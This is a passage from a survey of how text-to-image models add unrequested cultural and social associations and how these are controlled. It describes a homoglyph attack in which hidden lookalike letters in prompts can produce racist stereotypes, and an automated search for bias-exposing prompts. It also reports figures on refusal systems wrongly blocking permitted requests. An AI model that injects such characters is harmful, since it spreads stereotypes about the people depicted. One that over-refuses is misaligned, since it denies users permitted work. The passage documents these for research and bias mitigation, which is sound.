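A picture's fame does not guarantee that its title will evoke it in a model's output. In *The Iconicity of the Generated Image*, van Noord and Garcia (2025) studied 26 famous photographs, all present in LAION-5B, and found no sign that these had a special influence on Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 3.5. They prompted each model with a photograph's name, with that name after "A photograph of", and with a description, and generated 50 pictures each time.

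A data attribution program then compared the pictures from version 3.5 with the 26 photographs and a million other pictures. It rated the intended photograph as influential (at least a 1 per cent probability of influence) for 8 of the 26 names and 18 of the 26 descriptions used as prompts. Eight volunteers recognised the original behind 13 per cent of the pictures made from names and 26 per cent of those made from descriptions.

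These rates are lower than De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic's partly because the task was harder. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic's raters saw the original next to the generated picture, while van Noord and Garcia's volunteers had to remember it. Unlike De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic's descriptions, van Noord and Garcia's could name people and events, which helped a great deal. No volunteer recognised "Guerrillero heroico", Alberto Korda's portrait of Che Guevara, when the prompt was its title, but 57 per cent did when the description mentioned Guevara.

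Given the title of Dorothea Lange's photograph "Migrant Mother", both models consistently drew people with dark skin, who didn't look like the woman in the photograph. Van Noord and Garcia attribute this to the models' association with the common word "migrant", which was stronger than any link between the full title and Lange's picture.

The study shows that prompting a model with the name of a famous photograph seldom reproduces it. It is weaker evidence about how much famous photographs influence a model's images in general, because it tested only prompts aimed at those photographs and had no matching set of ordinary ones. "Raising the Flag on Iwo Jima" could still affect how a model draws soldiers with a flag when the user hasn't asked for that photograph.

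### One letter from another alphabet

A single character in a prompt can evoke a cultural association. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) replaced single letters in English prompts with *homoglyphs*, characters that look alike but have different computer codes. When they replaced the first letter of "A city in bright sunshine" with the Greek capital alpha, DALL-E 2 drew cities with traditional Greek architecture, two of which resembled Athens. When they used the Scandinavian letter Å, it drew cities by the water. Replacing the "o" in "of" with a Korean, Indian or Arabic character in "A photo of an actress" changed the women's faces, clothes and jewellery.

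DALL-E 2 still drew a city or an actress when the rest of the prompt was ordinary English, so a failure to understand the request can't explain the change.

Struppek and colleagues traced the effect to CLIP's text encoder, which gives characters from the same script similar embeddings. They subtracted the embeddings of Latin characters from those of Korean ones and added the difference to the embedding of a normal English prompt. Stable Diffusion's pictures looked more Korean, although the text hadn't changed. They then retrained only the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to treat five lookalikes as the Latin letter o. This removed nearly all of the effect and barely changed the quality of the pictures.

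Because the image network stayed the same, the retraining is good evidence that the encoder supplied the link between a letter and a culture. CLIP probably learned this link the way it learns associations for pieces of invented words. In mostly English training data, Greek letters would tend to occur with pictures from Greece. A version of CLIP trained on about a hundred languages showed no significant association for any of the five scripts tested, which fits this explanation.

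Some characters are used in several cultures. The letter ọ, which occurs in Vietnamese and in several African languages, produced Vietnamese features in DALL-E 2 but African ones in Stable Diffusion. The effect could disappear in longer prompts, presumably because a single letter has less influence among many words.

Struppek and colleagues worried that someone could hide such letters in shared prompts to produce racist stereotypes. But they also suggested that users could add a character from their own script to move the pictures away from the models' Western defaults.

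### The same prompt in fourteen languages

Researchers soon tested whole words and sentences too. *Navigating Cultural Chasms* (2023) describes experiments that translated parts of prompts into ten languages. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, ran a larger test in which the language of the prompt competed with a culture that the prompt named. (The title stands for "surface over semantics", where the surface is the language and script of a prompt and the semantics its meaning.)

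They combined 171 cultural identities with "person", "man" and "woman" in three wordings, such as "A photo of a German person". This gave 1,539 English prompts, which native speakers translated into 13 other languages. Seven models drew a picture from each prompt, about 150,000 in all. The score for a picture with embedding e is

SoS = cos(m, e) − cos(u, e)

- m is the average embedding of all pictures for the same identity, such as German, in every language.
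- u is the average embedding of all pictures from prompts in the same language, such as Finnish, for every identity.

If a Finnish prompt for a German person gives a picture with a similarity of 0.60 to the average for Germans and 0.70 to the average for Finnish prompts, the score is −0.10, which means the language influences the picture more than the stated identity does.

Six of the seven models had negative averages. SDXL had the lowest at −0.048, then Kandinsky 2.1 at −0.043, and Kandinsky 3 was nearly neutral at −0.007. The exception was AltDiffusion, a model trained for many languages, which averaged 0.05. Even AltDiffusion followed the language more than the identity for Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which its training had not included.

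Holtermann and colleagues report that every model except AltDiffusion had a "strong" tendency to follow the prompt's language in at least two languages. They call the tendency "strong" when the median score is in the lowest quarter of all combinations of model and language. Some combinations will always fall in that quarter, so the label is relative and doesn't show how large the effect is.

Three people from different countries checked 450 of the pictures by choosing which of five cultures each one showed. The score agreed with their majority choice for 74 per cent of the pictures. Agreement was only 51 per cent for English prompts, perhaps because those pictures were too varied to have a meaningful average. The results were similar for pictures of houses in a smaller test with seven languages.

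A vision-language model described the pictures, and the researchers looked for words that were unusually common for a particular model and language:

| Prompt language | Model | What the descriptions mention | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | A Stable Diffusion model (version not specified) | trees | over 68% |
| Chinese | Kandinsky 2.1 | blood | over 24.7% |
| Amharic | Stable Diffusion 3 | words such as "arid", "sandy" or "bush" | over 20% |
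| Hindi | AltDiffusion | sarees | over 16% |
| Hindi, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Amharic | Kandinsky 3 | words such as "butterflies" or "dreamlike" | over 30% |

None of the prompts asked for trees, blood or butterflies.

Holtermann and colleagues generated images from intermediate layers of the text encoders in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Kandinsky 3 to see where the prompt's language takes effect. The scores were close to zero for almost all languages in the early layers, and the influence of the language grew in later ones. In Kandinsky 3, it then faded for European languages but kept growing for most Asian ones. The researchers suggest that an encoder with too little training in a language relies on the look of the text because it can't extract the meaning.

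### Culture or confusion

A picture can get a negative score without reflecting a culture. If a model drew the same blank wall for every Amharic prompt, the walls would still get negative scores, because they would resemble the average for Amharic more than the average for Germans.

The butterflies in Kandinsky 3's pictures are the clearest sign of poor understanding, because they appear for six languages with little in common culturally. The model apparently defaults to butterflies when it can't interpret the text. The blood in Kandinsky 2.1's pictures is harder to classify. The researchers also found blood and scars in pictures from Japanese, Korean and Arabic prompts, which makes a specifically Chinese association less likely.

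Both causes probably contribute to the Finnish trees. The model seems to detect that the text is Finnish, which it associates with forests, but to extract too little meaning from it to draw the person requested. AltDiffusion's results support this view, since the prompt's language had less influence in most of the languages it was trained on. Turkish is a partial exception. AltDiffusion wasn't trained on it either, yet Holtermann and colleagues don't list it among the languages that overrode the stated identity.

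Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) report a seemingly opposite result in *Where Culture Fades*. They translated plain descriptions of objects, such as "silver milk jug", into 15 languages and used them as prompts. Two vision-language models then labelled each picture with one of the associated cultures or as "unrecognisable". The label matched the prompt's language for only 9 per cent of SDXL's pictures, 15 per cent of FLUX.1-dev's, 23 per cent of AltDiffusion's and 25 per cent of Stable Diffusion 3.5's, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance. Most of the pictures looked culturally neutral or followed English-language conventions.

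When the prompt also named the culture, AltDiffusion's figure rose to 44 per cent. Shi and colleagues conclude that models have the cultural knowledge but that a plain noun activates it too weakly. Their test supports this for AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion, the only two models they ran it on.

The two studies are compatible if language can change a picture without making it culturally accurate. SDXL responded most to the prompt's language in Holtermann and colleagues' test, yet its pictures were the hardest to match with a culture in Shi and colleagues' test. Much of SDXL's sensitivity to language may therefore come from errors in interpreting prompts. The comparison is rough because one study used prompts for pictures of people and the other used prompts for pictures of objects.

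Translating a title could help to separate the causes of what a model draws. If a model drew a prism for "The Dark Side of the Moon" in Finnish, it would be linking the translated title to the album, which has a prism on its cover. A moonlit Finnish forest would suggest an association with the language, while a picture with neither a moon nor a prism would suggest that the model had not understood the prompt. An ordinary moon would be harder to interpret. Captions about the album rarely translate its title, so even a model fluent in Finnish might never have learned the connection.

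Holtermann and colleagues think the language of a prompt should sometimes affect the picture. A user who asks for "the house of the president" may expect a building from a country where people speak the prompt's language, but a medieval knight should look the same in every language. Commercial systems may also change a prompt's language before the image network receives it. Urman and colleagues found that DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every rewritten prompt in English, while GPT-Image-1.5 returned 52.6 per cent of its rewritten prompts in other languages.

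## Social stereotypes in images from neutral prompts

A prompt such as "a photo of an engineer" doesn't specify gender, ethnicity, age or class, but the picture has to show a particular person in particular clothes. The details a model adds across many such pictures reveal what it associates with the word "engineer".

In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about everyday activities, objects and settings. Five models each generated 200 images per prompt, and a program discarded images with no people or with people of different genders. In the remaining 2.3 million, women mostly appeared in scenes of care and human contact, and men in technical or physical work.

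Abstract qualities have connotations of class and place as well as gender. In *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had four recent models draw people with and without each of 70 qualities. For "a successful person", 62.8 per cent of the pictures showed a man in a suit at an office desk. Prompts about pleasure most often produced women in swimwear on a beach, followed by women in silk robes with wine. About a fifth of the pictures of unsuccessful people showed tattered clothes, ruined surroundings or other signs of hardship.

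A personal name alone can lead image generators to produce stereotypes. In *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, Kayser-Bril put the names of German candidates for the 2024 European election into harmless prompts, such as one about giving a speech. Some names led the generators to add headscarves, Turkish or Thai flags, or angry faces. He gives no counts because he distrusts automatic judgements of age, gender and race, so these examples don't show how often this happens.

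### Baselines for calling a default a stereotype

Suppose women appear in 10 per cent of a model's pictures of engineers. That is well below an equal share of 50 per cent, but close to the real share in a country where 15 per cent of engineers are women. If women appear in 25 per cent of the training pictures of engineers, the model has also exaggerated an imbalance in its data. Calling the pictures stereotyped is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says which of these comparisons they mean.

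The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) uses separate terms for some of these findings. *Representation bias* means that the pictures favour some groups over others. *Stereotyping bias* means that they link a group to roles or traits the prompt didn't request, and *amplification bias* means that the groups' shares in the pictures move away from those in the training data. It treats all three as measurements and doesn't specify which shares would be right.

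What people themselves associate with a word can also serve as a baseline. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues compared their pictures with an earlier study in which people from several countries listed situations where they considered a value important. They measured variety as an effective number of situations:

N = 1 / (π₁² + π₂² + … + πₙ²)

Here πᵢ is the share of pictures, or answers, that contain situation i. Four equally common situations give N = 4, while one situation with a 97 per cent share gives N just above 1. The average N was 15.2 for people and 3.5 for the models. People associated success with sports training and exams as well as careers, whereas the models mostly drew office work. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because listing situations is a different task from drawing one person.

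### Do models exaggerate their training data?

Many studies report that image generators amplify the biases in their data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, argue that most of the apparent effect comes from comparing the wrong texts. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 on 62 occupations, with 500 pictures for each of four prompts, and calculated

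A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures for an occupation, and T is the percentage in training pictures whose captions mention that occupation. A is how much further G is from 50 per cent than T is. If women make up 10 per cent of the generated engineers and 25 per cent of those in the training pictures, A is 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. The average A for version 1.4 was 12.57 percentage points.

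But the training captions differ from the test prompts. About 60 per cent of the captions stated the person's gender, which the prompts deliberately left out, and caption writers did so more often when that gender was unusual for the occupation. A gender word appeared in 68 per cent of the captions for female mechanics, compared with 30 per cent for male mechanics. Pictures captioned "mechanic" without a gender word therefore show a higher share of men than pictures captioned "mechanic" overall. Words can also differ in meaning, as with "president", which in captions often referred to the heads of companies or clubs, while the model drew heads of state.

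The apparent amplification shrank as Seshadri and colleagues made the texts more alike:

| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| The random captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure makes the model look better than it is, because many of those captions specify which gender to draw. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05. In the guidance formula from the section on defaults, p(s|c) has to come from captions that resemble the prompt.

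*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* cites Seshadri and colleagues for an example of amplification, in which women make up 25 per cent of engineers in the training images but 10 per cent in the generated ones. Seshadri and colleagues had used the example to show how such a drop can be mistaken for amplification. In training images whose engineer captions contained no gender words, the share of women was also about 10 per cent.

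The correction changes the explanation of the bias but not the images. Someone who types "engineer" still gets few women, because the model has learned that an engineer whose gender isn't mentioned is usually a man. Some amplification also remained, ranging with the prompt's wording from 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" someone in the occupation to 8.72 for "a portrait photo". Seshadri and colleagues couldn't determine how much of it came from the CLIP text encoder, because the encoder's training data are secret.

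Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) add in *How I Met Your Bias* that amplification isn't a fixed property of a trained model. They trained small models on pictures with a known correlation, such as handwritten digits whose background colour usually matched the digit. The generated pictures followed the correlation less often than the training pictures under weak guidance and more often under strong guidance. More denoising steps had a similar effect to stronger guidance. For the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", between 94.9 and 98.7 per cent of the people Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew were men, depending on the number of steps.

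Roos and colleagues did not calculate the share of men among comparable lawyers in the training data, so their results for lawyers show only that the bias varies with the settings. The surplus of palm trees that Bohacek and colleagues found is better evidence that large models can exaggerate patterns in their training data, but it concerns objects, not gender.

### Requests that contradict a default

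In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well an explicit request can override a social stereotype. They started from two collections of sentence pairs used to test language models for stereotypes. A language model turned each usable pair into a neutral prompt, a stereotypical prompt and an opposite prompt for the same scene. For example, "A person sprinting on a track field" is neutral, the version with "a Black person" is the one the source records as the stereotype, and the version with "a White person" is the opposite.

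Qwen-Image drew three pictures from each prompt, and two vision-language models scored how strongly each picture showed the stereotype, from 0 to 5. The team then calculated which way the neutral picture leaned:

lean = |n − a| − |n − s|

The scores n, s and a are for the neutral, stereotype and opposite pictures. A positive lean means the neutral picture's score is closer to the stereotype picture's than to the opposite picture's. The team kept the 1,831 of 4,705 prompt sets whose average lean was positive according to at least one judge.

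In these sets, Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52 per cent of the neutral pictures and its opposite in 5 per cent. With GPT-5.4 as a stricter judge, the figures were 37 and 3.5 per cent. The team had selected sets with a stereotyped default, so these rates do not describe prompts in general. The selection did find lasting tendencies, since with new starting noises 61.2 per cent of a sample of kept sets leaned towards the stereotype, compared with 8.7 per cent of rejected ones. Twelve human raters also judged 100 of the associations and called them real stereotypes in 76 per cent of their answers.

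The next table groups the sets by how many of the three neutral pictures showed the stereotype.

| Neutral pictures with the stereotype | Success when the prompt requests the stereotype | Success when it requests the opposite | Stereotype drawn despite a request for the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 38% | about 38% | 2.8% |
| One or two | 80.9% | about 53% | – |
| All three | 97.3% | 54% | 31.0% |

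Part of the contrast between the rows may arise because some attributes, such as nationality and sexual orientation, are hard to draw or recognise. Sets about them tend to fall in the first row and fail in both directions. In the last row, all of the neutral pictures showed the stereotype. Asking for the opposite reduced that to 31 per cent, with another 15 per cent showing neither version. An explicit request therefore gives some control, but not reliably. For some scenes it never worked. When asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", for example, Qwen-Image drew a man in every picture the team sampled.

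Stable Diffusion 3, which was not used in the selection, had the same problem. Where its own default was strongest, 47.6 per cent of the pictures showed the stereotype even though the prompt asked for the opposite. The team tested two commercial models on the neutral prompts only. GPT Image 2 matched the prompts best of the four models but also had the highest average stereotype score, 3.49. A model can evidently get better at following prompts and still keep its defaults for details they leave out.

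Dai and colleagues then tried to weaken Qwen-Image's defaults without retraining it. One method had a language model rewrite the neutral prompt. The other, called steering, shifted the prompt's embeddings away from a text with the stereotype and towards a text with the opposite. Because a method could avoid a stereotype simply by drawing something else, they scored the results as

S = 100 × average of Y(1 − b/5)

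where b is a picture's stereotype score, and Y is 1 if the picture still matches the neutral prompt and 0 if it doesn't. The unmodified model scored 27.4.

| Method | No stereotype supplied | Stereotype looked up by a program | Correct stereotype supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 26.6 | 30.3 | 36.0 |
| Steering with the two attributes, such as "man" and "woman" | – | 29.1 | 35.3 |
| Steering with the two explicit prompts | – | 27.9 | 36.9 |

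The program found the correct stereotype for 40 per cent of the prompts. When the team removed the correct stereotype from the program's list, to simulate one that nobody had recorded, no method beat the unmodified model. Even the best results are uncertain, because a different judge rescored 297 of the sets and found less stereotyping but no significant improvement in S.

### Searching for prompts that expose bias

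Repairs of this kind depend on knowing which stereotype a prompt evokes, and lists of known stereotypes can't cover everything that people type. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, look for such prompts automatically. In their method, Bias-Guided Prompt Search, a language model writes a prompt one token at a time, with instructions not to reveal the person's gender or ethnicity. At each step, the program keeps the beginnings with the highest values of

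J = log P(s) + λ · log P(a | s)

- s is the prompt so far, and P(s) is its probability according to the language model, which keeps the text readable.
- P(a | s) is the probability that the resulting pictures show attribute a, such as "male". A simple classifier estimates it from the image network's internal activity, averaged over several pictures.
- λ sets how much the bias counts compared with readability.

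The team compared this search with prompts that the same language model wrote without guidance. They tested the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two versions that other researchers had modified to reduce bias, and removed prompts that revealed the gender. Each cell shows the share of the target gender without the search and with it (λ = 100).

| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Search for men | Search for women |
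|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% → 91% | 27% → 66% |
| Treated by retraining the text encoder | 59% → 76% | 36% → 42% |
| Treated while generating (DiffLens) | 44% → 67% | 56% → 71% |

On a standard list of occupation prompts, 49 per cent of the people drawn by the version with the retrained encoder were men, so it would have passed an ordinary test for balance. The retraining had apparently worked for prompts like those on the list but less well for others. Results for ethnicity were weaker. The search raised the share of Black people in the original model's pictures from 6 to 27 per cent but had no effect on the DiffLens version. In the version with the retrained encoder, a search for white people produced fewer of them than the unguided prompts did.

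The words that changed the proportion of men and women in the images were mostly ordinary. "Focusing", "thoughtful", "computer" and "saxophone" were associated with men, and "library", "garden", "cozy" and "tending" with women. Adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65 to 95 per cent. A prompt for an artist produced a man in 58 per cent of the images, but a woman in 84 per cent when it included "ethereally beautiful".

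Some of these additions are hardly neutral. Many readers would also picture a woman on reading "ethereally beautiful", and one of the published examples contains the word "her". A search for extreme cases also can't measure how often users encounter them. It is useful because it finds phrases that a test of job titles would miss, and Plitsis and colleagues suggest adding these phrases to the data used to reduce bias in models.

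### What the prompt rewriter adds

Prompt rewriters also add descriptive words of this kind. Urman and colleagues examined these additions in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", and combined each with 31 pairings of a country or region and a language, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. For every prompt, they measured how far naming the place moved the rewritten text from the version with no place:

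markedness = 1 − cosine similarity of the two rewritten prompts

The United States had the lowest average score in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, so a living room with no stated location is closest to an American one. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47. A high score can be reasonable, because a Finnish living room may well look different. It is more serious that the rewriters used the same few words for a country whatever the subject. For several Swiss and Nordic pairings, at least one of the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77 to 96 per cent of the rewritten prompts. For Finland, the rewriters added snow and birches even to prompts about advertising or politics. For Egypt they added pyramids and hieroglyphs, and for Mexico they added sombreros and cacti.

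To separate the rewriter's effect from the image network's, the team gave both the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten ones to SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2, which have no rewriter. Kangaroos and the outback became typical of the Australian pictures, and pubs and cobblestones of the British ones, only with the rewritten prompts. For India, by contrast, the image models added bindis, dhotis and curry even with the original prompts, and the rewriter added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. The experiment covered only four English-speaking settings and one company's rewriter, though a smaller test on Switzerland had consistent results.

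Prompt rewriting accounts for only some of the stereotypes in the commercial systems. Depending on the system, between 33 and 46 per cent of the words that distinguished descriptions of a country's pictures also distinguished its rewritten prompts. The others appeared only in the descriptions, so they may come from the image network or from the model that wrote the descriptions.

A prompt rewriter can also work against a stereotype. Kayser-Bril found that DALL-E 3 expanded a short prompt about the politician Martin Häusling dining with staff into a scene with a Middle Eastern woman, a Hispanic man, a Black woman and a South Asian man. Users of the ordinary interface could not see the expanded prompt. Varied pictures from such a system are therefore no evidence that the image network has lost its default, which may return without the rewriter.

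### Judgements by the people depicted

Most of the scoring in these studies was automated, and automated scores can differ from human judgments. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared SDXL's and DALL-E 3's pictures of people with mental disorders. An automatic analysis found SDXL's pictures more negative, while human raters found DALL-E 3's more negative.

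Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, had people judge pictures of their own cultures. Google's Gemini made 312 pictures from 13 prompts for each of eight countries. One prompt was "Generate an image of a birthday party in" followed by the country's name. The prompts named the place but didn't specify clothes, houses or wealth. For each country, a member of the research team and two or three others from the same culture rated the pictures and then discussed them.

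The evaluators found stereotypes in nearly 75 per cent of the pictures and considered about half of those demeaning. Ugandan evaluators called 60 per cent of the pictures of their country demeaning, partly because Gemini drew poor, rural scenes even for the capital, Kampala. Nigerian evaluators objected to only 3 per cent of theirs. Swiss evaluators found a stereotype in every picture but considered none demeaning, because the pictures resembled the idealised image that Switzerland presents to tourists. One Ugandan evaluator feared that the pictures of her country would keep tourists away.

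Each country had only three or four evaluators, too few to rank Gemini's treatment of the countries by these percentages, and people from the same country often disagreed. The only Swiss German in the Swiss group objected to Bavarian lederhosen, which the French-speaking Swiss had accepted as Swiss. Irish evaluators laughed at the constant pints of Guinness, but those living abroad minded them more, because the pictures reminded them of slights they had experienced there. In the South Korean group, only the youngest evaluator called several pictures demeaning, partly because the faces had the double eyelids that Korean beauty standards favour.

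Kiden and colleagues found more agreement in groups of similar people, such as the Irish and Pakistani groups, which were made up of women of about the same age. High agreement may therefore reflect the choice of evaluators more than the pictures. In the Nigerian group, two men gave good ratings to one picture of a Nigerian, but the only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found it demeaning.

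## Ways to control unrequested associations

Once people judge an association unwanted, they can act on it at four points: in the request, during image generation, in the trained weights, or in the training data. Each kind of control requires someone to know something in advance, so the style of the unnamed illustrator that appears for "a fox in snow" is harder to control than the man in a suit at an office desk whom models draw for "a successful person".

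### Rules about artists' names

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a refusal that triggers when a user requests a picture in the style of a living artist. The company called this a conservative approach while it learned how artists used the tool. Axios' *ChatGPT's new image generator blurs copyright lines* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it still blocked the styles of individual living artists but allowed "broader studio styles". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, ChatGPT applied this distinction unevenly at first, refusing some requests for the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli and fulfilling others.

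It is unclear whether the refusal still applies. *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which cover OpenAI's later image models, describe checks on prompts, uploaded images and finished pictures, but neither mentions artists' names.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that violates other people's intellectual property rights, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* cites this policy for one of the company's image models. Neither the policy nor Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* has a rule about artists' names or styles. American copyright law does not protect a style as such, so a general ban on violating intellectual property rights may permit most imitation of style. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (2026) is much stricter, barring artists' names from the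 prompts, titles and keywords of generated pictures, even in phrases such as "inspired by".

To enforce a rule about artists' names, a provider needs a list of artists or a language model that recognises them. The rule misses any style that a user describes without naming. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, tried a filter that deleted references to an artist's style from the prompt. Prompts that described Van Gogh's brushstrokes and colours still produced his style.

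The rule is even less relevant to the foxes, because it governs what users ask for. Someone who types "a fox in snow" has not asked for the illustrator and may never have heard of them. A check on the finished picture could in theory catch the style, but it would need reference works by every protected artist and a reliable measure of style. Frochte's results show that the best-known measure often gives the wrong painter the higher score.

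Refusals can also block permitted requests. OpenAI ran tests with difficult prompts from human testers, covering all its policies and not just artists. Checks on prompts and outputs alone wrongly blocked 5.9 per cent of permitted requests. When the chat model could refuse as well, this rose to 14.4 per cent, while the share of cases without forbidden output rose only from 95.5 to 97.1 per cent. On prompts that resembled ordinary use, the full system wrongly blocked 0.7 per cent.

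The simplest way to control a connotation is to make the request more specific, for example by asking for "a successful woman in her bakery". The user has to notice the default first, and the model may still draw the stereotype, as Qwen-Image did with its male mover.

### Negative prompts

A *negative prompt* is a text that describes what the picture should not show. The sampler uses it in place of the blank caption in the guidance formula:

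ε̂(guided) = w · ε̂(zₜ, t, c) + (1 − w) · ε̂(zₜ, t, n)

Here c is the prompt and n is the negative prompt.

The idealised rule for styles changes in the same way:

share of s in the output ∝ p(s|c)^w × p(s|n)^(1−w)

The next table shows what three negative prompts would do at w = 2 in the case of the illustrator, who made 40 per cent of the training pictures captioned "a fox in snow". The percentages in its middle column are assumptions.

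| Negative prompt | Illustrator's share of pictures with that caption | Illustrator's share of the foxes |
|---|---|---|
| Blank, or a name the model doesn't know | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| A description, such as "violet shadows" | 20% | 64% |
| A text that works like the illustrator's name | 90% | 5% |

A negative prompt pushes a style below its share in the training data only if the style is more typical of the negative prompt than of the prompt itself, which here means a share above 40 per cent. The description falls short of that, so stronger guidance would increase the illustrator's share, from 64 to 83 per cent at w = 3. Negative prompts therefore work best on features named in the captions, which do not name the illustrator.

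The suit and the office are easier to avoid because captions mention both. But the sampler also moves away from whatever else the model associates with those words, and the model may just produce the next most common image of success.

Some fast models run without guidance, so they have no second estimate to replace. The formula also does not carry over directly to GPT-4o's image generator, which OpenAI says is an autoregressive model, not a diffusion model. It produces a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones.

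### Erasing a concept from the weights

Users can leave out a negative prompt. *Concept erasure* builds a similar subtraction into the model's weights, so that it applies to everyone who uses that copy of the model. An early and widely tested method is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023. It trains the network towards this target:

target = ε̂(zₜ, t) − η · [ ε̂(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂(zₜ, t) ]

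The caption c names the concept, and η sets the strength of the erasure. To erase "Van Gogh", a developer proceeds as follows:

1. The developer copies the image network. The original stays fixed, and only the copy will change.
2. The program generates a partly denoised picture from the prompt "Van Gogh".
3. The original network estimates the noise in this picture twice, once with "Van Gogh" and once with a blank caption.
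4. The difference between the two estimates is what the name contributes, such as swirling strokes, strong yellows and perhaps sunflowers. The program subtracts η times this difference from the estimate with the blank caption.
5. Training adjusts the copy so that its estimate for "Van Gogh" comes closer to the result.
6. The program repeats steps 2 to 5 with other starting noises and noise levels.

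Suppose the original network estimates 0.2 for one number in the grid with the blank caption and 0.5 with "Van Gogh". With η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the name now moves the estimate as far away from the style as it used to move it towards it. With η = 0, the target would be 0.2 and the name would have no effect. The method needs only a text that evokes Van Gogh, not his paintings.

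The target is the guidance formula with w = −η, so the rule for styles applies here too. With η = 1, each style has a weight of p(s)² / p(s|c). Suppose other post-impressionists account for 0.9 per cent of all training pictures and 15 per cent of those captioned "Van Gogh" (in group exhibitions, say), while unrelated styles account for 99 and 5 per cent. After erasure, the prompt "Van Gogh" would produce other post-impressionists in only about 0.003 per cent of pictures. Erasure therefore suppresses related styles as well as Van Gogh's own. This does little harm as long as it affects only prompts that contain his name.

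Ideally, the prompt "post-impressionist" would still give the broad brushwork and strong colours of Gauguin or Cézanne, without the swirls particular to Van Gogh, and prompts that name Gauguin or Monet would give the same pictures as before. The training target guarantees neither result, because it applies to only one caption. "Van Gogh" and "post-impressionist" probably have similar embeddings, and the model processes both with the same weights, so training that changes the response to one is likely to change the response to the other.

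Some of this spread is useful. Without it, the prompt "the painter of The Starry Night" would still produce Van Gogh's style, and "post-impressionist" might still default to it because he painted so many of the pictures with that caption. Too much spread would damage the model's rendering of Gauguin's style. The developer has to decide where to set the limit, because the formula doesn't include one.

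Erasing an artist's name doesn't work when a prompt such as "a fox in snow" produces an illustrator's style without naming the illustrator. The developer could only erase "a fox in snow", and the model would then avoid foxes and snow along with the illustrator's style. Erasing "successful" would similarly remove the word's meaning together with its connotation. People can sometimes recover erased content, so erasure doesn't guarantee that a concept is permanently gone.

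### Side effects on other concepts

*UnlearnCanvas*, a benchmark built on Stable Diffusion 1.5, measures side effects with 50 styles and 20 kinds of object. Image classifiers check whether the erased style has disappeared and whether everything else is still recognisable. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, list results for many methods. Four that change the weights show the range:

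| Method | Erased style gone | Other styles intact | Objects intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| CA | 60.8% | 96.0% | 92.7% |

UCE, which calculates new cross-attention weights directly, erased styles about as thoroughly as ESD but left fewer than half of the objects recognisable. CA did little damage to other styles but failed to erase the intended style in about four cases out of ten.

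The averages don't show how the damage is spread across styles. ESD's 81 per cent could mean that about nine of the 49 other styles were lost completely, or that every one of them failed a fifth of the time. The first column is also flawed, because a ruined picture counts as a successful erasure. The benchmark includes broad styles such as "Cartoon" and "Cubism", which are much easier to tell apart than two Russian landscape painters.

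Zhang and colleagues cite EraseBench, a 2025 benchmark, for the finding that erasing an object from a model mostly harms related concepts, and they tested whether the same holds for artists' styles. For each erased concept, they chose eight closely related concepts, eight moderately related and eight distant, then compared the model's pictures of all 24 before and after the erasure. If the damage were spread evenly, each group would receive 33.3 per cent of it.

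| Erased concept | Damage to close concepts | Damage to distant concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Artist's style | 34.5% | 32.5% |
| Object | 39.4% | 29.4% |

For styles, the damage was spread almost evenly. Replacing CSD with a measure of texture gave nearly the same result (34.3 and 33.7 per cent). These are shares of the damage, so they don't show that erasing a style does more harm in total. But the even spread is a problem for a common precaution, in which developers list neighbouring concepts that the erasure must preserve. When Van Gogh's style is erased, a list of Gauguin, Monet and other painters would miss about two-thirds of the damage.

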